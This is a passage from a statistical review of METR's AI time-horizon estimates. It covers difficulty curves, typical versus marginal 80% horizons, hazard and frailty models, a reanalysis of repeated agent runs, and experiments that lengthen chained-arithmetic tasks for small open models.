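METR's review had also tried splines, with less success. Nguyen and Fithian think their splines did better probably because the review fitted a separate one to each AI. Pooling the shape of the curve across AIs seems to help here, while assuming the same slope at every task length does harm.

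Because of the flat stretch, equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold increases, but the first is much easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8 outside the flat stretch and by 1.06 inside it. An AI would have to improve its odds of success on every task by about 21% to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, and about sevenfold to move it from 30 minutes to five hours.

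If that is so, horizons should have risen quickly through the flat stretch as AIs improved, but METR's plot shows no such jump. Nguyen and Fithian argue that this is because the plot comes closer to showing ability than horizons. When they plotted their estimated abilities *α*, stretched and shifted to fit METR's scale, the points almost reproduced METR's plot, with an *R*² of 0.996. Their own horizon estimates matched it less closely.

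This happens because the two models convert ability into time differently. In the baseline, the logarithm of the horizon is *α*/*β*. In the other model, *α*/*β* is a difficulty, and inverting *f* converts it to a human time. The estimate of *α* depends on an AI's results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only some of them, so assuming a straight line hardly changes the estimate. METR's plot can therefore be a good record of growing ability even though its times between 2 and 30 minutes are unreliable.

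This makes the exponential trend seem better supported than the human-time units used to express it. The statistical models never use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth. But a forecast that AI will soon do month-long tasks also depends on converting ability to human time at lengths far beyond the 30 hours their data cover. They see no prior reason to expect *f* to stay straight there. AI would reach month-long tasks sooner than the trend suggests if *f* were flatter at those lengths, and later if it were steeper. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added the following month make it possible to start checking the shape of *f*, though the human times for those tasks are mostly estimates, and errors in them could create false bends or hide real ones.

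*BRIDGE* (2026) found a simpler relation. It fitted an item-response model, with a separate discrimination parameter for each task, to several benchmarks and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It also found that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. The linear relation is compatible with the finding above, because a line can fit well overall and still miss a local flat stretch. But *BRIDGE* also uses the line in reverse, to infer the human times of new tasks from AI performance alone. If two-minute and half-hour tasks are equally hard for AI, this method can't tell them apart.

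The cause of the flat stretch is still unknown. It may reflect something general about software work, or only the tasks METR happened to include at those lengths. In METR's review, the statistician Alexander Barry warns that with about 230 tasks spread from one second to 30 hours, the kinds of task common at a particular length strongly influence the results.

### Typical and marginal success

Unequal difficulty also makes "80% success" ambiguous. Moss (February 2026) argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. In his item-response model, each task has its own discrimination, and its difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount. He estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

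The typical 80% horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds at 80% of randomly drawn tasks. The two horizons are equal at 50%, where the harder and easier tasks cancel out, but they differ at 80%. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on the average task, or odds of four to one, and that being one standard deviation harder or easier changes the odds by a factor of four. Its chance is then 50% on the harder task, which is 30 points lower, and 94% on the easier one, which is only 14 points higher, so the average of the two is 72%.

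Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. He concluded that METR had computed something close to the typical horizon, but that estimating how often an AI will succeed requires the marginal one. Assuming exponential growth, his model predicts 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029 by the typical measure and October 2030 by the marginal one.

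Two people working on METR's estimates replied in the comments. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original study, pointed out that METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, hard and easy. It never computes an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot produce a typical horizon. The failures on unusually hard tasks are already in the data and make the fitted curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon. Kwa also thought better data on human times would make METR's 80% horizons longer.

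Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one. But Barry's Bayesian model, which also computes marginal horizons, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. He attributed part of this difference to his choice of data, since his 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too. Most of the differences were within the margins of error.

Barry suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because some task times were guesses, which can be badly wrong. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that would really take four, the task will seem unusually hard for AIs given its recorded length. Moss estimated one spread for timed and guessed tasks together, so errors in the guesses counted as real differences in difficulty. Barry handled the two kinds separately and calculated horizons for timed tasks only.

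Moss withdrew the claim that METR's method gives the typical horizon. He still doubted that it gives exactly the marginal one, because he thought calculating that requires explicitly averaging over the unequal difficulties. He also thought that, because the public data include only one human time per task, 80% horizons estimated from them depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Even a spread of a factor of 4.7 can't explain the whole gap between 21.1 and 0.8 minutes. On a bell curve, 80% of tasks are less than 0.84 standard deviations harder than average. With equal discrimination, the spread can shorten an 80% horizon by at most a factor of 4.7^0.84, or 3.7, which would reduce 21.1 minutes to just under six. If METR's original 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is used to set the slope, the marginal 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, close to METR's 15.

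Some other part of Moss's model must explain the rest. The most likely cause is that the model gives each task its own discrimination, because even a strong AI will often fail a short task with very low discrimination. Kwa was also unsure why Moss's marginal figures were so low.

Nguyen and Fithian's later results are also evidence against a tenfold error. Their second model averages over unequal difficulties, as Moss recommends, and lets their spread vary with task length. For the strongest AIs, it still gives nearly the same success curve as a plain logistic fit.

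Moss was right about the distinction but probably wrong about the size of METR's error. METR's 80% horizons seem reasonable, or if anything too short, for a task drawn at random from its suite. They are much less useful for predicting success on a particular task, which an AI may fail no matter how many times it tries.

### How much the modelling choices matter

Barry's review for METR also measured how much other reasonable choices would change the horizons. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading AI, because its estimate depended most on assumptions, since so few tasks were too hard for it.

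He tried about a dozen curves. One kept METR's formula but capped success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Some had thicker tails, so failures on easy tasks distorted them less, and others followed local averages with no fixed formula. For recent AIs, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all the results stayed within METR's published intervals.

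Errors in human times could matter about as much. If a suite's recorded times are noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that were overestimated, so AIs that complete them get credit for longer tasks than they have done. As a simple check, Barry counted every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, which shortened the 50% horizons of recent AIs by 10–15%.

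He then used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more and more random error to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extends that pattern backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. The unadjusted figures for the last three curves are calculated from Barry's percentages.

| Curve | Before noise adjustment | After noise adjustment | After adjustment, private tasks only |
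|---|---|---|---|
| METR's formula | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| One slope for all AIs | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

After the adjustment, the four curves nearly agree, and the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The adjusted figures are still rough. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150%. He couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

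Another correction has the opposite effect. METR's human times leave out people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

The last column of the table excludes the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite and include the RE-Bench problems that had raised Opus 4.6's estimate. On four of those problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. Its strength in optimisation therefore added hours to an estimate that people read as a general time horizon for software.

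For most other AIs, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. The 80% horizons changed more, and for many recent AIs they fell.

### Few tasks at the lengths that matter

Barry considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. This is partly because there are few tasks at any particular length. During 2025, the leading AIs' horizons passed through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR's first suite had just 14 tasks.

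When attempts at the same task mostly agree, repeating them does little to make up for a shortage of tasks. At worst, all attempts at a task agree, so 14 tasks give only 14 independent results, and a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. With a typical slope for the curve of success rate against task length, 13 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in task length. METR also fits its curve to shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the random error but makes the estimate depend on the curve's shape.

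METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take humans one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. Only six tasks fell in that range, and most were cybersecurity contests. The estimate may therefore reflect Claude's skill at cybersecurity in early 2025 more than the length of software task it could handle.

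Developers could also benefit from such a small set, even without meaning to. METR had published the topics of its HCAST tasks, and many of those in the critical range were in cybersecurity or machine learning, where AI companies were already trying to improve their models. Extra training in those two fields could lengthen the measured horizon with little effect on other software work. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any company trained for METR's tasks.

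The enlarged suite helped somewhat, and METR (2026) reported tighter confidence intervals for recent AIs. But the best AIs soon reached task lengths for which the suite again had few examples. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because there were far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones.

The shortage affects individual horizons more than the long-run trend. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between AIs are a little more reliable because their results are correlated, but METR still sees little point in caring about a lead of 10% or 20%. Horizons have grown more than a thousandfold since 2019, so a twofold error in one of them barely changes the slope of the trend. The same error matters much more in a trend fitted to a single year, when the horizon may have grown only fourfold.

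## What survival curves and repeated runs can show

One way to estimate success rates on long tasks from results on short ones is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance that an agent that hasn't yet failed will fail in the next unit of a task. If the hazard rate follows a simple rule, a forecaster can use the success rate measured at one task length to calculate the rate at any other.

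### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest rule is a hazard rate that never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it as an explanation of METR's first results. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through the first hour of a task then also has a 50% chance of getting through the second, no matter what happened in the first. The success rate at length *t* is

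$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

so METR's 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life, measured in human time. Success is 25% at twice the horizon and 12.5% at three times. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64%.

The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the hazard is constant, it doesn't matter how finely the chain is divided, so a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. This also explains why an agent with a one-day time horizon can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both right.

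Ord overlaid exponential curves on METR's plots for six agents. They fit about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one free parameter instead of two. He did not formally compare the fits. A hazard rate that halves every seven months would also explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had been growing at the same speed.

Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon is 59 minutes, that gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, not far from METR's figure of 15. Ord estimated that if horizons doubled every seven months, AI would reach 99% success on tasks of any given length about four years after reaching 50%. At the 89-day doubling time that METR later measured, the lag would be about 18 months.

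Human performance didn't fit the rule. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at catching their own earlier mistakes, but he also noted that the curve could reflect a mix of people with different abilities. In a footnote, he added that a mix of tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than any exponential, even if the hazard is constant within each task.

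### Weibull fits and Ord's revision

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, the usual next step up from a constant hazard:

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$$

The scale *s* sets how fast failures accumulate overall, and the shape *κ* determines how the hazard changes with elapsed length. The hazard is constant when *κ* = 1, rises when *κ* is larger and falls when it is smaller. With *κ* = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed length doubles. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of *κ* as about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models.

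Less than two weeks later, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every AI model. He didn't treat the new curve's better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. If the new curve is right, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

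The estimates of *κ* hardly changed from older models to newer ones. Newer models improved because their hazard was lower at every point in the task. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, with a more human shape, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. Its *κ* was similar to the others', which puzzled him, though he noted that the data for any one model are noisy.

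The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. Here are three curves for an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Curve | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 0.4% | 39 minutes | 104 seconds |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 35% | 9% | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |
| METR's formula, *β* = 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 21 minutes | 23 seconds |

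The last two are nearly the same at four hours and at 80%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about four. The gap was wider in Hamilton's actual fits, where Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the one from METR's formula. METR's formula, which statisticians call log-logistic, fitted slightly better overall. Ord still leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but his main conclusion was that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

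That seems right, since the tail of either curve depends heavily on results elsewhere in the range. The human fit is another reason to distrust the Weibull's tail, because *κ* = 0.37 would mean that people who succeed half the time on two-hour tasks have a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second.

### How frailty makes a hazard appear to fall

A falling hazard (*κ* below 1) can come entirely from differences between tasks. Ord took it to describe what happens as an agent works through a task, but the data he used record only whether an agent finished a task, not when it went wrong, and the short and long tasks are different tasks.

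Demographers have known about this problem since at least 1979, when James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard wrote about frailty in human populations. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collected the ways in which hidden differences in risk can mislead. In its simplest case, 80% of a cohort face a constant hazard of 0.06 per unit of time and the other 20% a constant hazard of 0.01. Although no individual's hazard changes, the cohort's hazard falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.014 by time 75, because more than nine in ten of the survivors then belong to the second group.

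Their example is released prisoners. The longer former convicts have been free, the less likely they are to reoffend. This could be because each of them gradually reforms, or because some reformed on the first day and the rest never will. With AI agents, the "survivors" at long task lengths are mostly successes on easy kinds of task, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard one-hour tasks.

Pooling can even hide a rising hazard. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, both groups' hazards grow exponentially, but the cohort's hazard climbs, drops suddenly when the frailer group dies out, and then climbs again. In a subtler case, which Vaupel, Manton and Stallard had explored for human mortality, the cohort's hazard rises more slowly than either group's, so anyone judging by the population figures would underestimate how fast individuals age.

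*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) may be a similar case. It reports that the hazard accelerates as AI agents work through a long series of decisions. It also projects success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100 steps, from an average reliability of 61% per step. If reliability were 61% at every step for all agents and tasks, the success rate at eight steps would be about 2%. The projected rates fall much more slowly, possibly because they average over agents or tasks with very different reliabilities. If so, the paper reports an accelerating hazard alongside a pooled success curve that flattens out.

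A falling pooled hazard is useful when a task's difficulty is unknown. If an agent gets through the first hour without a mistake, the task is probably one of the easy ones, so the risk in the second hour is likely lower. This inference fails when the difficulty is already known. A falling pooled hazard also doesn't support the idea that agents become more dependable the longer they work on a task.

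### What a single-run curve leaves open

Zhao worked out how much METR's curve reveals about hazards within a task once tasks can differ. In his model, task *i* has a frailty *Z*, a number that multiplies its hazard throughout. An agent's chance of completing it is

$$p_i = \exp\{-Z_i\,(t_i/s)^{k}\}$$

The shape *k* is the equivalent of *κ* for a single task. When *k* = 1, each task has its own constant hazard, and when *k* is above 1, each task's hazard rises. METR's curve shows only the average of *p* over tasks of the same length. The curve's shape depends on both *k* and how widely *Z* varies.

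Zhao's first result is that every log-logistic curve with *β* ≤ 1 is also a mixture of constant hazards. The case *β* = 1 is easy to check. Let the tasks' constant hazard rates *λ* follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*. Averaging their survival curves gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

which is exactly METR's formula with *β* = 1. For a smaller *β* the distribution of rates has a different form, but one always exists. So Ord's original idea could hold for every task in the suite and METR would still see the curve it does. The same goes for any Weibull curve with *κ* ≤ 1. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, he got a *κ* of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for leading models.

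The second result is more general. Within this model, a log-logistic curve with slope *β* can come from any within-task shape with

$$k \geq \beta$$

and from no other. For a Weibull curve the condition is *k* ≥ *κ*. The pooled curve therefore sets a floor under *k* and no ceiling. An estimate of *κ* = 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls within tasks (*k* = 0.6), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises steeply (*k* = 3). More data of the same kind can't narrow this down, however precisely they fix the curve. Only the opposite finding would be informative, because a *β* above 1 requires a *k* above 1.

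The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon shows which case applies. In METR's formula, *β* is at most 1 whenever this ratio is at least 4. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 6, so their published horizons leave all three possibilities open, except at a ratio of exactly 4, where they leave two.

The value of *k* affects how much an agent's chance of success falls when a particular task is made longer. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time at a specific one-hour job, doubling the job's length with more of the same work lowers its chance to 71% with *k* = 0.6, 64% with *k* = 1 and 41% with *k* = 2. METR's formula with *β* = 0.8 would lower an average success rate of 80% to 70%, but that result applies to randomly drawn tasks of the two lengths. Using it for the single job assumes that the slope fitted across all tasks also holds for each one.

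### Running the same task twice

METR's repeated runs supply information that the single-run curve lacks. If an agent has probability *p* of completing a task and its runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability *p*². In Zhao's model, squaring *p* doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long:

$$p_i^2 = \exp\{-2Z_i(t_i/s)^k\} = \exp\{-Z_i(2^{1/k}t_i/s)^k\}$$

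This is true of every task, so it is also true of the average. Write *S* for the single-run curve and *m*₂ for the curve of double success. With task length on a logarithmic scale, *x* = log₂ *t*,

$$m_2(x) = S(x + 1/k)$$

The double-success curve is the single-run curve shifted towards shorter tasks by 1/*k* doublings. A constant hazard means a shift of exactly one doubling, a rising hazard means a smaller shift and a falling hazard a larger one. The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* = 0.8, using three values of *k* that Zhao plots:

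| Within-task shape *k* | One run succeeds at 2 hours | Two runs both succeed at 2 hours | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 50% | 33% | 50 minutes |
| 1 (constant) | 50% | 36% | 60 minutes |
| 2 (rising) | 50% | 43% | 85 minutes |

All three agents have the same METR curve at every length, but they differ in how often their runs agree. The rough reason is that when *k* is high, success on any one task drops steeply with length. The average over tasks can then be as shallow as METR's curve only if the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and when they do, an agent tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. The frequent unanimity in METR's results is therefore a hint that *k* is high.

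If an agent passes four of six runs, estimating *p*² by squaring 4/6 gives 44%, which is too high on average because it also pairs each run with itself. Zhao counts only pairs of different runs. Six of the 15 pairs, or 40%, are double successes. He fits METR's formula to the single-run results, then shifts that curve sideways until it matches the double successes, and reads off 1/*k*.

Zhao proves, without assuming a Weibull form, that if the average hazard within tasks never increases, the shift is at least one doubling at every length. A shift reliably below one doubling is therefore evidence against both constant and declining hazards.

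Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, calculated how much shorter a task must be for four runs in a row, rather than just one, to succeed half the time. Averaged over models, tasks had to be 2.33 times shorter on METR's set of 170 and 2.39 times shorter on the set of 228. With a constant hazard, they would have to be four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the two averages correspond to a *k* of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría treated them as a gap in reliability, not as evidence about hazards within tasks.

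### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases, which contain about 42,000 runs on the older suite of 170 tasks and 24,000 on the newer suite of 228. The suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. He kept AI models that had at least 60 tasks run more than once. He counted a model as leading if its 50% horizon was 100 minutes or more, which gave five leading models in the older release and ten in the newer.

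His estimates of *k* rest on assumptions that the data can't verify:

- Given a task's difficulty, an agent's runs on it are independent.
- The distribution of difficulty is the same at every task length.
- METR's log-logistic formula describes the single-run curve correctly.
- The scheduling of runs, the decisions to repeat them and the removal of runs with technical errors had nothing to do with how the runs turned out, and the choice of tasks with enough runs does not distort the comparison across lengths.
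- The mix of task sources does not change with length in a way that alters the shift.

To interpret *k* as showing how the hazard changes during a task, we also need the prefix assumption, and Zhao's own experiments showed that this assumption can fail.

The clearest finding is that Zhao's analysis of repeated runs did not detect the declining hazard that Ord inferred from the pooled curve. Zhao repeated the analysis with different weights, subsets of tasks and choices of runs, which gave 626 usable confidence intervals for 1/*k* from all pairs of runs and 43 more from runs made at different times. A declining hazard would put 1/*k* above 1, but none of the intervals lay entirely above 1. The intervals share much of the same data, so they are far from being 669 separate tests, and failing to detect a decline doesn't prove there is none.

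Evidence for a rising hazard is less consistent. In the main analysis, 1/*k* was reliably below 1 for all five leading models in the older release and nine of the ten in the newer. Correlated runs could produce this result artificially. For example, if METR launches several runs together and they share a server fault, they will tend to fail together, and the extra agreement looks like a high *k*. In one of Zhao's worked examples, a correlation of just 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate of 1/*k* from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37.

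He therefore also made estimates using only cross-batch pairs, in which the two runs come from batches started at different times. Nearly simultaneous problems can't affect these pairs, though a cause common to several batches still could. The table gives the estimates of 1/*k* with 95% intervals. A dash means the release had no leading-model estimate or too few cross-batch pairs.

| AI model | Older release, 170 tasks | Newer release, 228 tasks |
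|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

All five intervals in the older release and three of the five in the newer one are below 1. For o3 and GPT-5, the older single-run curves already pointed the same way, with *β* estimated at 1.07 and 1.11. The other results depend more on the repeated runs. Zhao did not correct for the number of intervals he calculated, and with so few models, small changes could alter the count, as the interval for GPT-5.3-Codex is only just below 1.

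The newer result does not hold when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people. None of the ten leading models then has an interval below 1, though three of five still do in the older release. With only estimated-time tasks, none of the six models with enough data has an interval below 1. This is partly because smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also move closer to 1. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median 1/*k* is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with human-timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated-time tasks.

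The pooled figure is lower than the figure for either group. The comparison is rough because the three medians cover somewhat different sets of models, but pooling unlike tasks can produce this kind of result. Estimated times are also much more common among the longest tasks, and Zhao proves that such a change in the mix can raise or lower the estimated shift. In an invented case with a true 1/*k* of 0.5, the estimate is 0.70 under one arrangement and 0.32 under another. Zhao names the changing mix and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but has not established that either is responsible.

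Errors in the times could also have hidden a rising hazard. If recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the single-run curve becomes shallower and 1/*k* comes out too large. Zhao used the noise model from Barry's review for METR and extrapolated back to zero noise, which lowered the leading models' median 1/*k* from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older. But when the recorded time is an expert's guess, the true times may instead scatter around it. 1/*k* then needs no correction, but Zhao's procedure still lowers it.

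The model's assumptions can be checked without outside data, because the curve for three successes in a row should imply the same *k* as the curve for two. The two estimates of *k* differed significantly for five of 20 AI models in the newer release and three of 31 in the older one. Among the leading AI models, only one of 15 failed the check, so the assumptions look more tolerable for them than for weaker ones.

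An anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, which Zhao learned of after posting his first version, reached a similar answer in a different way. Its title calls the declining hazard "a pooling artefact". It used repeated runs to estimate the whole distribution of frailty without assuming a particular form, and also found within-task shapes above 1. Because it also used METR's data, the agreement is more reassuring about the method than about the tasks.

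On this evidence, Ord gave up the constant hazard too quickly, at least as a description of individual tasks. The case for a rising hazard is decent for the older suite and weak for the newer one. A *k* above 1 does not necessarily mean that agents get worse as they work through a task. Each task in METR's data has only one length, so the same *k* would appear if tasks that take people twice as long were more than twice as hard for AI from the first step.

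## Experiments that lengthen the same task

METR's curve describes what happens during a task only if the prefix assumption holds. Under this assumption, the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard for an agent as the same hour would be if it were the whole task. METR's data are not enough to test this, because each task has only one length and the data include only final results.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at a 24-step job and 45% of the time at a 48-step job that starts with the same 24 steps. If the assumption holds, the agent gets through the first half of the long job 90% of the time and then through the second half 50% of the time. But the first half may be harder in the long job, with success rates of 60% for the first half and then 75% for the second. Both accounts give 45% overall. Zhao proves that this ambiguity exists whenever each task's success rate falls with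 length. Only unusual results, such as a higher success rate on the longer version, could contradict the assumption.

Benchmarks that sort tasks by number of steps don't isolate the effect of length, because the longer tasks are different tasks and may be harder from the first step. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated phone apps, GPT-5 succeeded at 44% of tasks with up to five steps, 31% of those with six to ten and 14% of longer ones. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) found a similar association across 120 tasks and warns that this doesn't prove that length causes failure.

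To test the assumption, an evaluator can give an agent each task at two lengths and check at a fixed step whether each run is still correct. If the assumption holds, the difference in results between a task's two versions is as likely to favour the long one as the short one. The evaluator can then randomly flip the signs of these differences many times and count how often the resulting average is as large as the real one.

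### Chained sums at two lengths

Zhao ran this test on a chain of simple sums. The prompt gives a starting digit and two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the model has to work out

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

for each step *k* in turn. Zhao chose the numbers so that every result is a single digit. The 48-step version has the same starting digit and the same first 24 entries in each list as the 24-step version, followed by 24 more.

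Zhao ran four experiments, three on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and one on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both models reason before answering. Each experiment used 100 new instances of the task, with eight runs per instance at each length. He wrote down his plans and froze the code before collecting each set of results, but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry.

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48. The short version did better for 65 instances and worse for 17. The other experiments agreed:

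| Experiment | Lengths compared | Drop on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7–20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8–18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3–17.6) |
| Decomposition, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1–14.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0–36.7) |

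The prefix assumption is therefore false for this task on both models. A step that a model does reliably in a short task can become harder because the task is longer, so a success rate measured on short tasks may not hold for longer ones.

The forecast error can be large. Assuming a constant hazard, the pilot's 24-step results alone would predict 76% success at 48 steps (87% squared). Allowing for differences between instances would raise that prediction, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right.

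Most of that shortfall arose in the second half. If the second half were no riskier than the first, each instance's success rate at 48 steps would be at least the square of its rate at 24. In the pilot, the rate at 48 steps was on average 50 percentage points below that square. This comparison uses only runs of the long version, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. It shows that the hazard rose during the task, at least for some instances.

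The risk grows during a task here, and the early steps are harder in a longer task, so both explanations that METR's data leave open apply. An estimate from end-of-task results attributes both effects to a rising hazard. When Zhao applied his repeated-runs method to the pilot's end-of-task results, he got a within-task shape *k* of about 7.4, but successive checkpoints within the long runs gave about 3.8. The gap might not be this large for METR's tasks, but the values of *k* estimated from them could be too high for the same reason.

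### Why the shared steps became harder

The long version differs from the short one in two ways, because its lists are longer and it asks for more results. Zhao separated these by adding versions with the instruction to output only the first 24 values (48 for gpt-oss-20b). He could then lengthen the lists without asking for more results. The table splits the drop in accuracy into the effect of each change, in percentage points:

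| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Add the instruction to the short version | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Double the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Ask for twice as many results and remove the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists had the largest effect on both models. For Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to the prompt, far fewer than researchers usually use to study the effects of long inputs. The last change had a clear effect only on gpt-oss-20b. Part of that effect may come from the 69 of its 800 long runs that gave no readable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, the total drop would be at least 22.8 points.

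It is less clear why longer lists do harm. The model might read the wrong entry, but it also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, and the extra reasoning could have introduced errors. Zhao tested whether the wrong results matched what the model would get by reading an entry one or two places from the correct one. About 68% of the errors he could check did, but 38% also matched a slip of five or six places, so many of the matches are probably coincidences.

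The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th result, its failure rate in each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, and either change could explain the lower failure rate. Splitting up a long job might also help in practice, but only if someone can check the intermediate result.

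Zhao also tested whether accuracy falls only when the steps depend on each other. In another version, he wrote out each sum in full, so the model needed neither the previous result nor the lists. Accuracy on the first 24 sums still fell by 3.6 points when the task had 48 sums. The drop on the chain was larger, at 9.5 points, but the model had almost never failed on the short version of the written-out sums, and its odds of failure rose by a larger factor there than on the chain. Zhao calls the comparison inconclusive.

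### Less reasoning for each task

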